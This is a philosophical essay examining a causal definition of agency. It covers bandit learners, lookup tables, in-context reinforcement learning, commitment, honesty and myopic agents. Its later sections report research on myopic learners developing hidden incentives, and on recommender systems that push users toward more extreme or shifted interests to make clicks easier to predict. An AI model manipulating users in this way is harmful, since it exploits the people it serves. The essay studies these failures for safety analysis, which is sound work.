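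With the original machine, the tenth pull goes left about 93 per cent of the time. If the swap happens before an episode starts, the tenth pull in that episode goes right about 93 per cent of the time, even though the table's entries are unchanged. If both arms pay at the same rate, the tenth pull is equally likely to be left or right, by symmetry, whatever the rate. So if we take the tenth pull as the decision, the history table meets both conditions exactly, without a tolerance or averaging in the limit. This makes it a cleaner case than the repaired thermostat, provided we can count the earlier pulls as something that shaped the policy.

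### Where memory ends and policy begins

Much depends on that proviso. The one-bit controller already raised the question of whether a stored test result is part of a system's policy or its observations, and the history table shows that the question applies much more widely.

Take any learner with a fixed learning rule. It has a memory $m$, a rule $f$ for acting on its memory and a rule $g$ for updating it:

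$$a_t = f(m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t, a_t, r_t).$$

For the Q-learner, $m$ is the pair of entries, $f$ is "pull the arm with the higher entry", and $g$ is the update above. Substituting the second equation into the first, again and again back to the start, gives

$$a_t = F(a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}),$$

where $F$ depends only on $f$, $g$ and the initial memory, and so never changes. (If the learner sometimes acts at random, $F$ gives probabilities.) Written out for ten pulls, $F$ is another history table with 349,525 entries. Its entry for five straight losses on the left is "right", because those losses would have brought the left entry from 0.8 down to about 0.26.

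The Q-learner's policy changes after the swap if we define it as the rule given by its two current entries, but not if we define it as $F$. Both descriptions are true of the same device. The history table can also be described as adapting. After eight pulls, only a small part of the table can still be used, and which part depends on the rewards the arms have given. One can call that part the current policy and say that it has adapted.

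The same description can be applied to people. A person's brain at birth, together with the laws by which experience changes it, fixes a map from everything that might happen to her to what she would then do, or at least to the probabilities of her actions. If that map is her policy, nobody has ever adapted a policy. Kenton and colleagues hold that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because humans would usually change their behaviour if suitably informed that their actions had different consequences, and are easy to inform in ordinary language. But someone who switches arms after hearing "the arms have been swapped" may have followed one rule throughout, which is to act on what she is told about the arms. To say that she adapts and the frozen table doesn't, we need a reason to count what she heard as a change to her policy rather than as another observation.

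Their repeated-bandit appendix contains one. It lets the first round's payout affect the second round's policy, then drops the first round. Finally, it merges each mechanism with its counterpart in the other round. Intervening on the merged policy sets it in both rounds, but observing it means observing only the second round's policy.

Once the model covers a single round, whatever the system carries over from earlier rounds must go into its policy, and whatever it receives within the round is an observation. I see nothing arbitrary in that part. The first step may still look as if it assumes the answer, because someone could just as well draw the arrow from the first payout to the second *choice*, which would make that payout an observation. But this drawing doesn't work once the first round is removed. The payout's mechanism would then act directly on the choice, giving it two mechanism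 variables, and the framework allows each object-level variable exactly one. The paper's first algorithm stops with an error in that case.

The length of a round, however, is up to the modeller, and the verdicts depend on it.

| Does the policy adapt? | Round = one pull | Round = ten pulls | Round = the system's whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen two-entry table | no | no | no |
| Q-learner | yes | yes | no |
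| History table | yes | no | no |
| Person | yes | yes | no |

A defender can reply that anyone who knows which game is being repeated knows how long a round is. This seems fair for the mouse, because the experimenter puts it back in the middle square each time, and Kenton and colleagues stipulate that it adapts only on the basis of previous episodes. The reply works less well for the bandit, because a single pull and a block of ten pulls both repeat. If a round is always the shortest unit that repeats, the history table adapts. If a round lasts as long as the system's memory, the history table doesn't adapt, but neither do the Q-learner and the person, because their memories last as long as they exist.

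The middle column gives the answers most people would want, but only because the table covers ten pulls. A table for twenty-pull episodes would need about 367 billion entries, and its policy for the last ten pulls could depend on the first ten. It would then adapt in the middle column too.

Kenton and colleagues already accept that the labels depend on the choice of variables, and they warn that the level of detail may affect whether a model contains any agents at all. But in the case of the thermometer and its blueprint, the only difference was which variable was the decision, while here two reasonable models of one device differ on whether it makes decisions. No one will want rounds so long that people stop adapting, so a defender of the definition should use short rounds and accept that some tables adapt.

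### Block's machine

A well-known argument implies that the history table is a false positive, although the argument was originally about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible, then storing the list in a machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and types the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything for the whole hour, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

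Block's machine could never be built, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block estimates, on assumptions he admits are arbitrary, that there are around $10^{1500}$ hour-long conversations. His answer to this objection is that a claim about the concept of intelligence must also hold for machines that are merely possible. The history table works the same way as Block's machine, but its conversation partner can only say "paid" or "not paid", so it can be built on a laptop and the objection doesn't apply.

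An argument of the same form applies to the adaptation criterion, because the criterion depends only on behaviour. An experimenter measures a policy by watching what the system does over many rounds. The criterion therefore classifies two systems the same way if they would make the same choices after the same histories, whatever is inside them. If a Q-learner is an agent and a lookup table that reproduces its behaviour isn't, the criterion is wrong about one of them.

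The Q-learner and the history table differ internally. The Q-learner uses a single number as its estimate of the right arm, so raising that number from 0.3 to 0.9 changes its choices after a great many histories. Changing one entry in the history table affects its behaviour after only one history, and nothing in the table represents how good an arm is.

Whether this difference matters is less clear for agency than for intelligence. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies, but only because the person at the other end hears the questions. The programmers never hear what anyone says to the machine, so it has a capacity that the radio lacks. The same is true of the history table. When the designers of a thermostat learn that the heater now cools and build something different, they are the ones who adapt. When the history table ends up on the other arm,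 its author may not know about the swap. Block would reasonably credit the author with the cleverness, but the response to this particular swap took place in the table.

Kenton and colleagues use "agent" to mean a source of goal-directed influence. A defender who uses the word this way can accept the history table as another minimal agent, because it influences the payout systematically, regardless of who designed it. Someone who expects an agent to work out what to do will agree with Block, and will have to say whether the adaptation must come from the system itself.

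*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but blames its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This reply is hard to adapt to the bandit. Conversation is rich enough that a listener might find something wrong with what the machine says, but lever pulls copied from a Q-learner are identical to the Q-learner's own.

A defender could also add a condition on a system's inner workings, for example that its storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the task. The Q-learner needs two numbers however long it plays, while the history table roughly quadruples in size with every extra pull. Block considers a similar amendment to the behavioural account of intelligence. He objects that it abandons the behavioural account, since it depends on inner workings, and that it is ad hoc, since other unintelligent devices may still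 meet the condition. The first objection has considerable force against the adaptation criterion, whose appeal was that experiments on a system's surroundings would settle whether it is an agent.

### Frozen networks that learn

The redescription problem matters beyond the tables that philosophers fill in by hand, because engineers now train neural networks that adapt in much the same way while frozen. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes systems that solve new tasks without any change to their parameters, the numbers learned during training.

 

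The survey (2025) gives the usual explanation, still a hypothesis, that the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm as it processes a record of its recent actions and their results, which it receives along with the current observation. The parameters stay fixed while the record, or context, grows.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show in detail how this can work in a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Theirs has a single layer with a simplified ("linear") attention step. Its input is a matrix. Each column but the last describes one step of experience, including the reward, and the last column holds the current value estimates $\mathbf{w}$. One fixed matrix, $\mathbf{P}$, compares each reward with what $\mathbf{w}$ predicted. Another, $\mathbf{V}$, turns those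 errors into corrections, and the network outputs

$$\mathbf{w} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\,\boldsymbol\phi_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the prediction error at step $i$ and $\boldsymbol\phi_i$ encodes the situation and action at that step. This is the update of SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and in a bandit the two coincide. For the two-armed bandit, $\mathbf{P}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ would be eight-by-eight matrices. Fed one pull at a time with $\alpha = 0.2$, the network would reproduce the Q-learner's entries exactly. It would inherit the Q-learner's trouble with the second condition as well.

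Liang and Lai proved that suitable matrices exist, then trained networks to find them, using 5,000 randomly generated tasks with nine states and four actions each. The networks were trained only to imitate the SARSA update closely. The trained matrices had the predicted structure. They then froze the network and ran it on 100 new random tasks, feeding its output back in as the next set of value estimates and using those estimates to choose actions. Average returns rose quickly from near-random levels and approached those of the best possible policy, closely tracking the returns from the ordinary SARSA formula. The same frozen network also found the shortest safe path in a different type of task, walking along the edge of a cliff.

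The design limits what this proves about frozen policies. The network learnt to copy an algorithm that its trainers had chosen, and a separate program stores the value estimates between updates. Strictly, the frozen part is a learning rule, and the current estimates determine the policy. But this distinction matters here because a system can have fixed parameters and still change what it does when its actions have different effects.

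Two other papers are borderline cases. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) constructs a 15-layer transformer with standard softmax attention and applies one fixed set of parameters to 300 random tasks. The network estimates how good a given policy is but doesn't choose actions, so it shows adaptable predictions rather than an adaptable policy. *OLIVIA* (2026) keeps a language model frozen but adds a small decision layer, which treats each choice of action as a bandit problem and keeps learning from feedback. The system has frozen parameters only if we exclude this layer, and is otherwise an ordinary learner.

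The 2022 verdict by Kenton and colleagues that a learnt policy in general won't be an agent is right about networks that see only the current situation, which behave like the frozen table. For a network with a long enough context, their reason no longer supports the verdict, because the policy can change while the parameters stay frozen. Choosing longer rounds won't always restore the verdict. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports that the context can span several episodes, so such a network can change its behaviour in one episode because of what happened in earlier ones. Adaptation between episodes is what Kenton and colleagues asked of the mouse. Their phrase "in general" allows for exceptions, but these now include the networks studied in a whole research field, in-context reinforcement learning.

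Block didn't object to machines whose makers equip them with general ways of learning, and he accepted that the intelligence of such a machine would be its own. Liang and Lai's network is this kind of machine. Nobody wrote down its responses to the 100 new tasks, and its matrices apply one rule to all of them, although their numbers are as fixed as the entries in the history table. So if the history table isn't an agent, the reason can't be that nothing in it changes.

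## Agents that are committed, principled or uninformed

Some people are stronger false negatives than the frozen two-entry table. A man who dances every spring to bring rain would keep dancing even if the dance began to drive rain away, because he blames every drought on a missed step. A negotiator who has sworn never to sell below a certain price keeps to it after the market falls. A woman who never lies would tell the truth whatever the consequences. All three are agents by ordinary standards, yet their policies seem to stay the same when their actions have different effects. They do so for different reasons, so a revised definition that counts the dancer as an agent may still exclude the woman who never lies.

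### Would it adapt if it knew?

The dancer doesn't know what effects his dancing has. Kenton and colleagues allow for this ignorance, because they ask what a system would do if it knew that its actions had different effects.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) define a formal counterpart to this awareness clause in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*. They call an intervention visible to an agent if the agent has an opportunity to adapt its policy to it. Earlier work on causal games treated an intervention as visible either to every agent or to none, but in their version each agent can know about some interventions and not others. For example, a job applicant may not know about a firm's new hiring quotas, and the firm may not know that the applicant has another offer.

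With this clause, the dancer is no longer a counterexample, provided that he would stop if he knew. But the clause could also make the criterion impossible to refute. If the only evidence that a system knows about a change is that it adapts, a defender can explain any failure to adapt by saying that the system didn't know.

An experimenter can work out how long ignorance could plausibly explain the mouse's failure to switch. Suppose the cheese moves, so that $q$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1. A mouse that keeps going right now finds cheese in 30 per cent of rounds instead of 70 per cent. Each failure multiplies by 7/3 the odds that the cheese has moved, and each success divides them by the same factor. If the mouse starts with odds of a thousand to one that the cheese hasn't moved, it should switch once its failures outnumber its successes by nine, which takes about 22 rounds on average. If it is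 still going right after 300 typical rounds, it must have started with odds of around $10^{44}$ to one. It is then more reasonable to conclude that the mouse isn't after the cheese.

The rain dancer's theory is compatible with any number of droughts, so more failed dances won't teach him that dancing doesn't bring rain. But an experimenter can find out what he believes from his other behavior, such as how he bets. If he bets on rain after a good dance, he doesn't yet know that dancing doesn't work. If he bets against rain and dances anyway, ignorance no longer explains the dancing, and he probably dances for some other reason. The claim that he would stop if he knew is therefore testable, although convincing him may take years.

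The frozen table has no second behaviour to consult, and the clause may make it count as an agent. Its two entries are the closest thing it has to knowledge of the arms. If someone overwrites them with 0.3 and 0.8, it pulls right, so in a sense it too would adapt if informed. A defender can reply that informing a system means giving it information through its ordinary inputs, not overwriting its memory, and the frozen table has no input that could carry this information. That seems right, but the formal notion of visibility doesn't settle the matter, because the modeller lists which interventions each agent can see.

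"Knew" is also too strong. Mishra and colleagues describe two ways to persuade one prisoner, Alice, that she and her accomplice Bob will both go free if neither betrays the other. The designer can change the payoffs and hide the change from Bob, or change them, let Alice choose, and then change them back. Alice has the same reasons for her choice in both cases, although in the second her belief is false by the time the outcome is decided. The clause therefore concerns what an agent believes its actions do, whether or not the belief is true. This is a small problem when the subject is a person, because we have other ways of finding out what people believe. With an unfamiliar system, the experimenter would need some account of its beliefs before the test could show whether it was an agent.

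### Binding oneself

Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto their rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore his pleas until the ship had passed. While the Sirens sing, nothing he learns affects the ship's course, but steering is no longer one of his actions. He still adapts in the actions he has left, because he would plead and struggle differently if doing so had different effects.

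The negotiator example draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to back down, for example by staking his reputation on a price. Such a negotiator can still give in, but losing his reputation is one of the effects of doing so. If giving in no longer hurt his reputation, or if holding out became ruinous, he would change his policy. He doesn't change it after a modest fall in the market because holding out is still his best option, just as a perfectly rational mouse doesn't change its policy when the ice gets slightly slipperier.

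Mishra and colleagues use a small game to show the value of commitment. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to bottom, the follower does better with right, and the leader gets 3. A commitment to choose by tossing a fair coin is worth 3.5, and a commitment to choose top two-thirds of the time is worth about 3.67 if the follower then breaks a tie in the leader's favour. All these gains depend on the follower's knowing about the commitment. If the leader secretly commits to bottom, the follower stays with left and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2,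 but that is the payoff for top.)

The model represents commitment as an intervention that fixes the leader's policy and removes every arrow into it, so it treats commitment as something that happens to the leader. Her choice to commit raises her payoff from 2 to 3, but afterwards her policy responds to nothing, so by the adaptation criterion she is no longer an agent.

### A recommendation in return for help

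In the leader's game, the leader counts as an agent under the criterion before she commits. Red never does in the earlier case of Red and Blue, which Kenton and colleagues call non-descendant utility. Red's choice there affects Red's payoff only through Blue's policy. A version of this case with payoffs shows what the criterion misses.

Suppose that B can help A, which is worth 5 to A and costs B 1. A can recommend B to others at no cost, and the recommendation is worth 2 to B, but only if B helped. Let $R$ be 1 if A recommends B and $H$ be 1 if B helps. The payoffs are

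$$U_A = 5H, \qquad U_B = H(2R - 1).$$

| | B helps | B doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A recommends | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| A doesn't recommend | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A's policy is to recommend, B helps, because B gains by it. Otherwise B would lose by helping, so B doesn't help. A's policy therefore makes a difference of 5 to A, although $R$ doesn't appear in the formula for $U_A$.

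The algorithm holds B's policy fixed. If B helps with probability $h$, A expects $5h$ whether or not A recommends B. If the experimenter makes the help harmful, so that A loses 5 instead of gaining 5, A expects $-5h$ either way. The algorithm therefore draws no arrow from $\tilde U_A$ to $\tilde R$ and labels both $R$ and $U_A$ as chance variables. It correctly labels B's helping as a decision and $U_B$ as a utility, because B's policy responds to B's payoff when A's policy is fixed.

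The result would be the same if a website recommended everyone automatically. B's policy would respond to the website's, and nothing in the model would affect the website. An analyst who relied on the graph would conclude that getting help isn't A's reason for recommending B, just as it isn't the website's, but that would be wrong if A were shrewd.

Leaving B free to respond during the experiment doesn't fix the problem in a model with only these variables. A shrewd A would then recommend B when help is welcome and refuse when it is harmful, but the model can't represent this behaviour. In the framework, A's policy must depend on the other mechanisms in the same way whether the experimenter set them or they came about by themselves. When B's policy is fixed, A's policy doesn't vary with $\tilde U_A$. B's policy doesn't vary with $\tilde U_A$ either, since B doesn't care about A's payoff.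 A change in A's payoff therefore can't affect A's policy, so A never adapts in the model (given that it has a single solution, as Kenton and colleagues assume). A shrewd A adapts to the fact that B *will respond*, but $\tilde H$ represents only what B's policy is. Fixing B's policy in the experiment removes the response that A would adapt to, and the same problem affects other dispositions that vanish when tested.

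### Moving the test back in time

A defender can instead widen the time window to include the moment of commitment. Suppose A first decides whether to make a binding public promise, $C$, to recommend B, and B sees the promise before deciding whether to help. This creates an ordinary causal path $C \to H \to U_A$. B's policy is now a rule such as "help if A has promised", which the experimenter can hold fixed without stopping B from reacting to A.

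With that rule fixed, A promises when help is worth 5 and doesn't when it is worth −5. If B's behaviour no longer depends on the promise, A has no reason to respond to $\tilde U_A$. Both conditions for a terminal edge hold, so $C$ is a decision and $U_A$ is its utility. The wider window fully solves the problem for commitments of Schelling's kind, which have to be visible to work.

Some commitments involve no visible act. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier defended constrained maximisation, a disposition to cooperate with others who are disposed to cooperate, even when one would gain by cheating them. This disposition benefits people who have it because others can, at least sometimes, recognise it. In the example, B would see what sort of person A is. A modeller might add a variable for B's impression of A, but A's policy would have to affect it directly. The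 impression would then have two mechanism variables, which the framework does not allow.

Edward McClennen, another philosopher, defended a related idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even if, when the time comes, she would do better by abandoning it. Suppose recommending B lowers A's payoff by 1, so that once B has helped, A does better by not recommending B. If B expects this, B doesn't help, and both get 0. If A is resolute, A recommends B after being helped and ends up with 4, while B gets 1.

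Whether a resolute A adapts depends on when the experimenter intervenes. If A learns before adopting the plan that B's help will be worth only half a unit, A won't adopt it. If A learns this only after B has helped, A still recommends B. By Hammond and colleagues' distinction, only the first is a pre-policy intervention, because A selects the policy when adopting the plan. A defender can therefore run the test before A adopts the plan without inventing an exception for resolute people, since the framework already requires the experimenter to intervene before the system settles on its policy.

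But this rule has no obvious limit. The frozen table's policy also responds to changes made before the engineer finished training it, and the thermostat's policy responds to changes made before its designers finished. A defender can say that the resolute person formed her own plan, while someone else set the table's entries. That is plausible for a plan she adopted last week, but less so for a conviction she absorbed from her parents as a child, because nothing adapts unless the window includes the parents.

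### Valuing the act itself

The woman who never lies may know exactly what effects her statements have, and she may never have made any commitment. She just values telling the truth. Let $D$ be whether she tells the truth or lies, and $X$ be what happens as a result. Her policy doesn't respond to $\tilde X$, so the algorithm labels $D$ a chance variable.

The framework doesn't accommodate a utility for truth-telling itself, though that would be a natural one to give her. If $D$ were its own utility, the terminal edge would run from $\tilde D$ to itself, and Kenton and colleagues don't allow such loops. A modeller could add a separate variable $T$, "she told the truth", with an arrow $D \to T$. The test would then need a mechanism under which $T$ didn't depend on $D$, so $T$ could be false even when she had told the truth. Kenton and colleagues advise against such pairs because no value of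 one variable should ever rule out a value of another.

A more detailed description works better. Suppose someone asks her whether it is raining. Let $W$ be the word she says, "yes" or "no", and let $T$ now be whether her answer is honest. The link between $W$ and $T$ depends on a convention. If she and her listener agree that "yes" will mean no, she swaps her words, so her policy for $W$ responds to $\tilde T$. If she is reading lines in a play, honesty no longer depends on what she says, so the convention gives her no reason to choose one word over the other. The edge can therefore be terminal, and the test identifies her as an agent whose utility is honesty.

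Many principles can be redescribed in this way because they concern what a movement counts as, not the movement itself. For example, a monk who has vowed silence would breathe differently if his breathing began to make a noise. The redescription fails if someone values the choice itself. A speaker may care about having chosen honestly even if the wrong word comes out, and no effect of the choice can stand in for having made it honestly.

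One could drop the requirement that goals lie downstream. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, show what goes wrong. Their measure compares two ways of predicting a system's choices: guessing at random, and supposing that the system pursues a given utility with whatever degree of competence fits best. The score is the improvement in the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. With two options it runs from 0 to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time scores

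$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 + \log 2 \approx 0.19.$$

A system always scores zero for a utility it can't affect. But if the utility may depend on the action, every deterministic policy gets the top score, since some utility function rewards exactly what the policy does. The honest woman scores 0.69 for telling the truth, as does the frozen table for pulling left.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this triviality. One is to measure goals only over variables other than the system's actions, but this excludes the woman as well as the table. The other is to penalise complicated utility functions, but this excludes neither, because "pull left" is about as simple as "tell the truth". They also remark that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. The change of convention is one such intervention, since the woman changes her words to stay honest, while no comparable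 change makes the table do anything but pull left.

### Looking for a price

A defender might also say that the woman would lie if enough depended on it. Suppose honesty is worth 50 to her, so she lies if the benefit of lying is greater than 50. Kenton and colleagues let the experimenter impose any deterministic rule on a variable, but each variable has only finitely many values. If the largest benefit in the model is 10, no intervention makes her lie, and the definition doesn't count her as an agent. It would count her as one if the modeller added a benefit of 100.

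If the model includes a benefit large enough to make the honest person lie, she counts as an agent, as the defender wanted, but the algorithm gets her goals wrong. Her policy responds to the benefit's mechanism, so the algorithm labels the benefit as her utility. It has no label for honesty, which explains nearly everything she says. Someone who would lie only to save a thousand lives would appear in the diagram as a person who speaks in order to save lives. An absolutist, who wouldn't lie for any benefit, remains a false negative however large the model becomes.

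It is also unclear what counts as changing her policy. Perhaps she has always followed the rule "tell the truth unless a thousand lives are at stake". Her policy never changes if she observes the stakes in each round, but it does if the stakes belong to a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues object that the 2022 definition doesn't say what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that the algorithm finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse example and none in another, although the two diagrams represent essentially the same causal model.

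### Consequentialists instead of agents

One critic of the definition has suggested dropping the word "agent" and saying that the definition describes consequentialists, meaning any systems that choose their actions for the sake of the effects. The suggestion fits the original motivation well, since according to Kenton and colleagues, the reasons that move an agent are the outcomes it expects. MacDermott and colleagues likewise treat pursuing a goal as having a particular causal effect, and they acknowledge that not all philosophers share this view.

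With the new label, the woman who values honest choice is no longer a counterexample, because she is an agent but not a consequentialist. However, the definition would no longer cover agents in general, so someone who wanted to know whether a system was an agent of any kind would need another test. This may be acceptable for safety work, because the worry that a system will gather resources as a means to an end applies only to systems that choose means for their effects.

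The new label doesn't help with the other cases, however. The dancer dances to bring rain, so he is a consequentialist with a false belief, and the criterion still needs its awareness clause to include him. In the recommendation example, a shrewd A cares only about consequences and recommends B to get help worth 5. The algorithm still labels A's decision as chance, so the criterion has false negatives even as a definition of consequentialists.

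## Myopic agents

A consequentialist need not care about every consequence. A smoker may know what smoking is likely to do to him in forty years and give it no weight at all. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe this kind of short-sightedness, or myopia, with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. If $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, the agent maximises

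$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Distant rewards count as much as immediate ones when $\gamma = 1$, but only $r_0$ counts when $\gamma = 0$, which makes the agent strictly myopic.

Myopia is different from ignorance. The rain dancer would stop if he learned that dancing drove the rain away, but a strictly myopic agent may already know what will happen later, so telling it would not change its behavior. An experimenter who knows the answers can distinguish the two by asking the agent for forecasts and rewarding each one as soon as the agent makes it. A well-informed myopic agent will correctly predict its own later losses and then incur them anyway. The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies on the same distinction. Its predictor can forecast the effects of its own outputs, but each training run uses a fixed set of past data, so the predictor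 gains nothing in training by bringing those effects about.

A myopic agent may also know very little. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is optimal at goals it must reach in a single step, its policy puts no useful bounds on the probabilities with which its actions lead to different states. An observer can tell from its choices which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The policies of agents that can carry out long sequences of sub-goals reveal much more. For example, if an agent is optimal at sequences of up to 51 sub-goals, an observer can work out the probability of a fifty-fifty event to within 0.1 from its policy. A myopic policy is therefore compatible with good or poor knowledge of how the world works.

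### One now or ten later

Suppose a system can take 1 unit of reward now or wait and receive 10 at the next step. Waiting is worth $10\gamma$, so the system waits only if $\gamma$ is above 0.1.

| Discount factor | 10 later | 100 later | Later reward that would outweigh 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | take | take | none |
| 0.05 | take | wait | more than 20 |
| 0.5 | wait | wait | more than 2 |
| 0.95 | wait | wait | more than about 1.05 |

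The formal test uses three variables, the choice $D$, the reward now $N$ and the later reward $L$, with arrows $D \to N$ and $D \to L$. If $\gamma = 0$, the system still takes the 1 when the experimenter raises the later reward to a million or turns it into a punishment, so there is no edge from $\tilde L$ to $\tilde D$. But if the reward for taking now is changed from 1 to $-1$, the system waits, so there is an edge $\tilde N \to \tilde D$. This edge is terminal, because $N$ has no children and the system stops responding to $\tilde N$ when its choice no longer affects anything (given a fixed way of breaking ties). The algorithm therefore labels $D$ a decision, $N$ its utility and $L$ a chance variable.

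So a strictly myopic system is an agent with respect to near outcomes only. That seems right for the smoker, who acts for the sake of the next cigarette and not his lungs. The definition fails to count him as an agent only if the model leaves out the cigarette's immediate pleasure, and a modeller can fix that by adding it.

A system with $\gamma = 0.05$ ignores a later reward of 10 but waits for 100, so it passes the test with respect to $L$ if the model allows rewards that large. It passes even if the model doesn't allow them. The algorithm only requires the policy to respond in one setting of the other mechanisms, and there is a setting in which the immediate reward is the same whatever the system does. Any difference in the later reward then determines what the system does. The same is true if $\gamma$ is one in a million. The algorithm draws the same terminal edge from $\tilde L$ for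 that system as for one with $\gamma = 0.99$, and labels the later reward a utility in both cases.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how weak the sensitivity can be, but a graded measure could. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a reward ten steps away would have to exceed 10 trillion to outweigh 1 unit now. The label therefore reveals almost nothing about whether a system would give up anything today for an outcome next year. It separates this system from one with $\gamma = 0$, but the two will behave alike in nearly every situation in practice.

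### When the reward looks ahead

A system with $\gamma = 0$ can still come to serve distant outcomes if its immediate reward depends on someone's judgement about them. Suppose an overseer forecasts the later reward and adds the forecast to the immediate one. Waiting then earns $0 + 10$ immediately and taking earns 1, so the myopic system waits. If the later reward falls to 0.5 and the overseer finds out, waiting earns only 0.5, so the system takes the 1.

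The policy has responded to a change in the later reward, but only indirectly. Let $A$ be the overseer's approval. Changing $\tilde L$ changes $\tilde A$, the rule by which the overseer approves, and this changes $\tilde D$. If the experimenter holds the overseer's rule fixed, the policy no longer responds. The algorithm therefore draws no direct arrow from $\tilde L$ to $\tilde D$ and still labels the later reward a chance variable.

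Kenton and colleagues discuss a realistic case of this kind. A system that recommends content and is rewarded for clicks might push its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Tom Everitt and others had proposed to prevent this by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's real clicks. In their diagram, the recommendation $D$ affects the user's later opinion, $H_2$, and separately affects the predicted clicks, $U$. No arrow runs from $H_2$ to $U$, so the system seems to have no reason to change anyone's opinion.

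Whether that is true depends on where the user model came from. Suppose a mild article brings 3 clicks over the following week. An inflammatory one brings 2 clicks from users whose opinions stay the same, but 5 from users whose opinions it hardens. If engineers fit the model to past records of suggestible users, it predicts 5 clicks for the inflammatory article, and the system recommends that article. If the records come from stubborn users, the model predicts 2 and the system recommends the mild one. The way users react to content, $\tilde H_2$, has changed how predicted clicks depend on the recommendation, $\tilde U$, and so has changed the policy, $\tilde D$. This can happen even if the system considers only the predicted clicks. If the engineers derive the predicted clicks in a way that doesn't depend on how users react, $\tilde H_2$ doesn't affect $\tilde U$, and so doesn't change the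 policy.

Kenton and colleagues say that one can interpret the path from $\tilde H_2$ to $\tilde D$ as goal-directed influence on the user. This interpretation goes further than their second algorithm, which labels decisions and utilities from single edges and would label $H_2$ as chance. The path is also weaker evidence than a terminal edge. Suppose television hardens people's opinions whatever the system recommends. Past records would again show 5 clicks for inflammatory articles, and the system would again recommend them. Its policy would respond to how opinions form even though its recommendations had no effect on them. The second condition for a terminal edge is meant to exclude such cases. To show that the system exploits its influence, an experimenter has to establish that its recommendations changed the opinions that led to the extra clicks.

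The example also matters for safety analysis, where a common shortcut is to read a system's incentives directly off the object-level diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this is reliable only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. A user model fitted to past behaviour violates that condition, as does an overseer who learns from results.

### Learners that were meant to be myopic

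Setting $\gamma = 0$ in a program doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration, using small tests in which a learner could do better later by doing worse now. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. The first number has a variance of 1, so predicting just over 0.5 for it raises its expected squared error from 1 to just over 1.25 on the current step, but allows a lower error on the next.

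In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a unit and raises the next one by a whole unit. An agent that took both effects into account would cooperate if the discount factor $\gamma$ were above one half and defect if it were below, so a strictly myopic agent should always defect. Ordinary learners with $\gamma = 0$ almost always defected.

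Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, yet large populations often came to cooperate. Selection can favour learners that are benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Cooperation emerged even when selection used only the latest reward, apparently because a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated.

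Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ sometimes failed even without selection, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A Q-learner that seldom changes its move mostly receives a reward of −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating, so its Q-values for the two moves can stay close together even though defecting always gives a higher immediate reward.

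The experimenters tried a remedy close to the formal test for agency. They moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next learner to arrive. This amounts to a mechanism intervention that disconnects a learner's move from its own later reward. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of the ordinary learners, though it still reached 20 per cent in some small populations with frequent selection. So the policies had been responding to a delayed effect that each learner's discount factor excluded. In the experiments with selection, the whole population and the selection step together made up the system that adapted to this effect.

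Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender in which every recommendation shifted users' interests, with or without selection. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, selection made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. It increased this shift only among learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Moving learners between copies of the environment worked less well here than before and was not an effective remedy.

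### Myopic training with a far-sighted overseer

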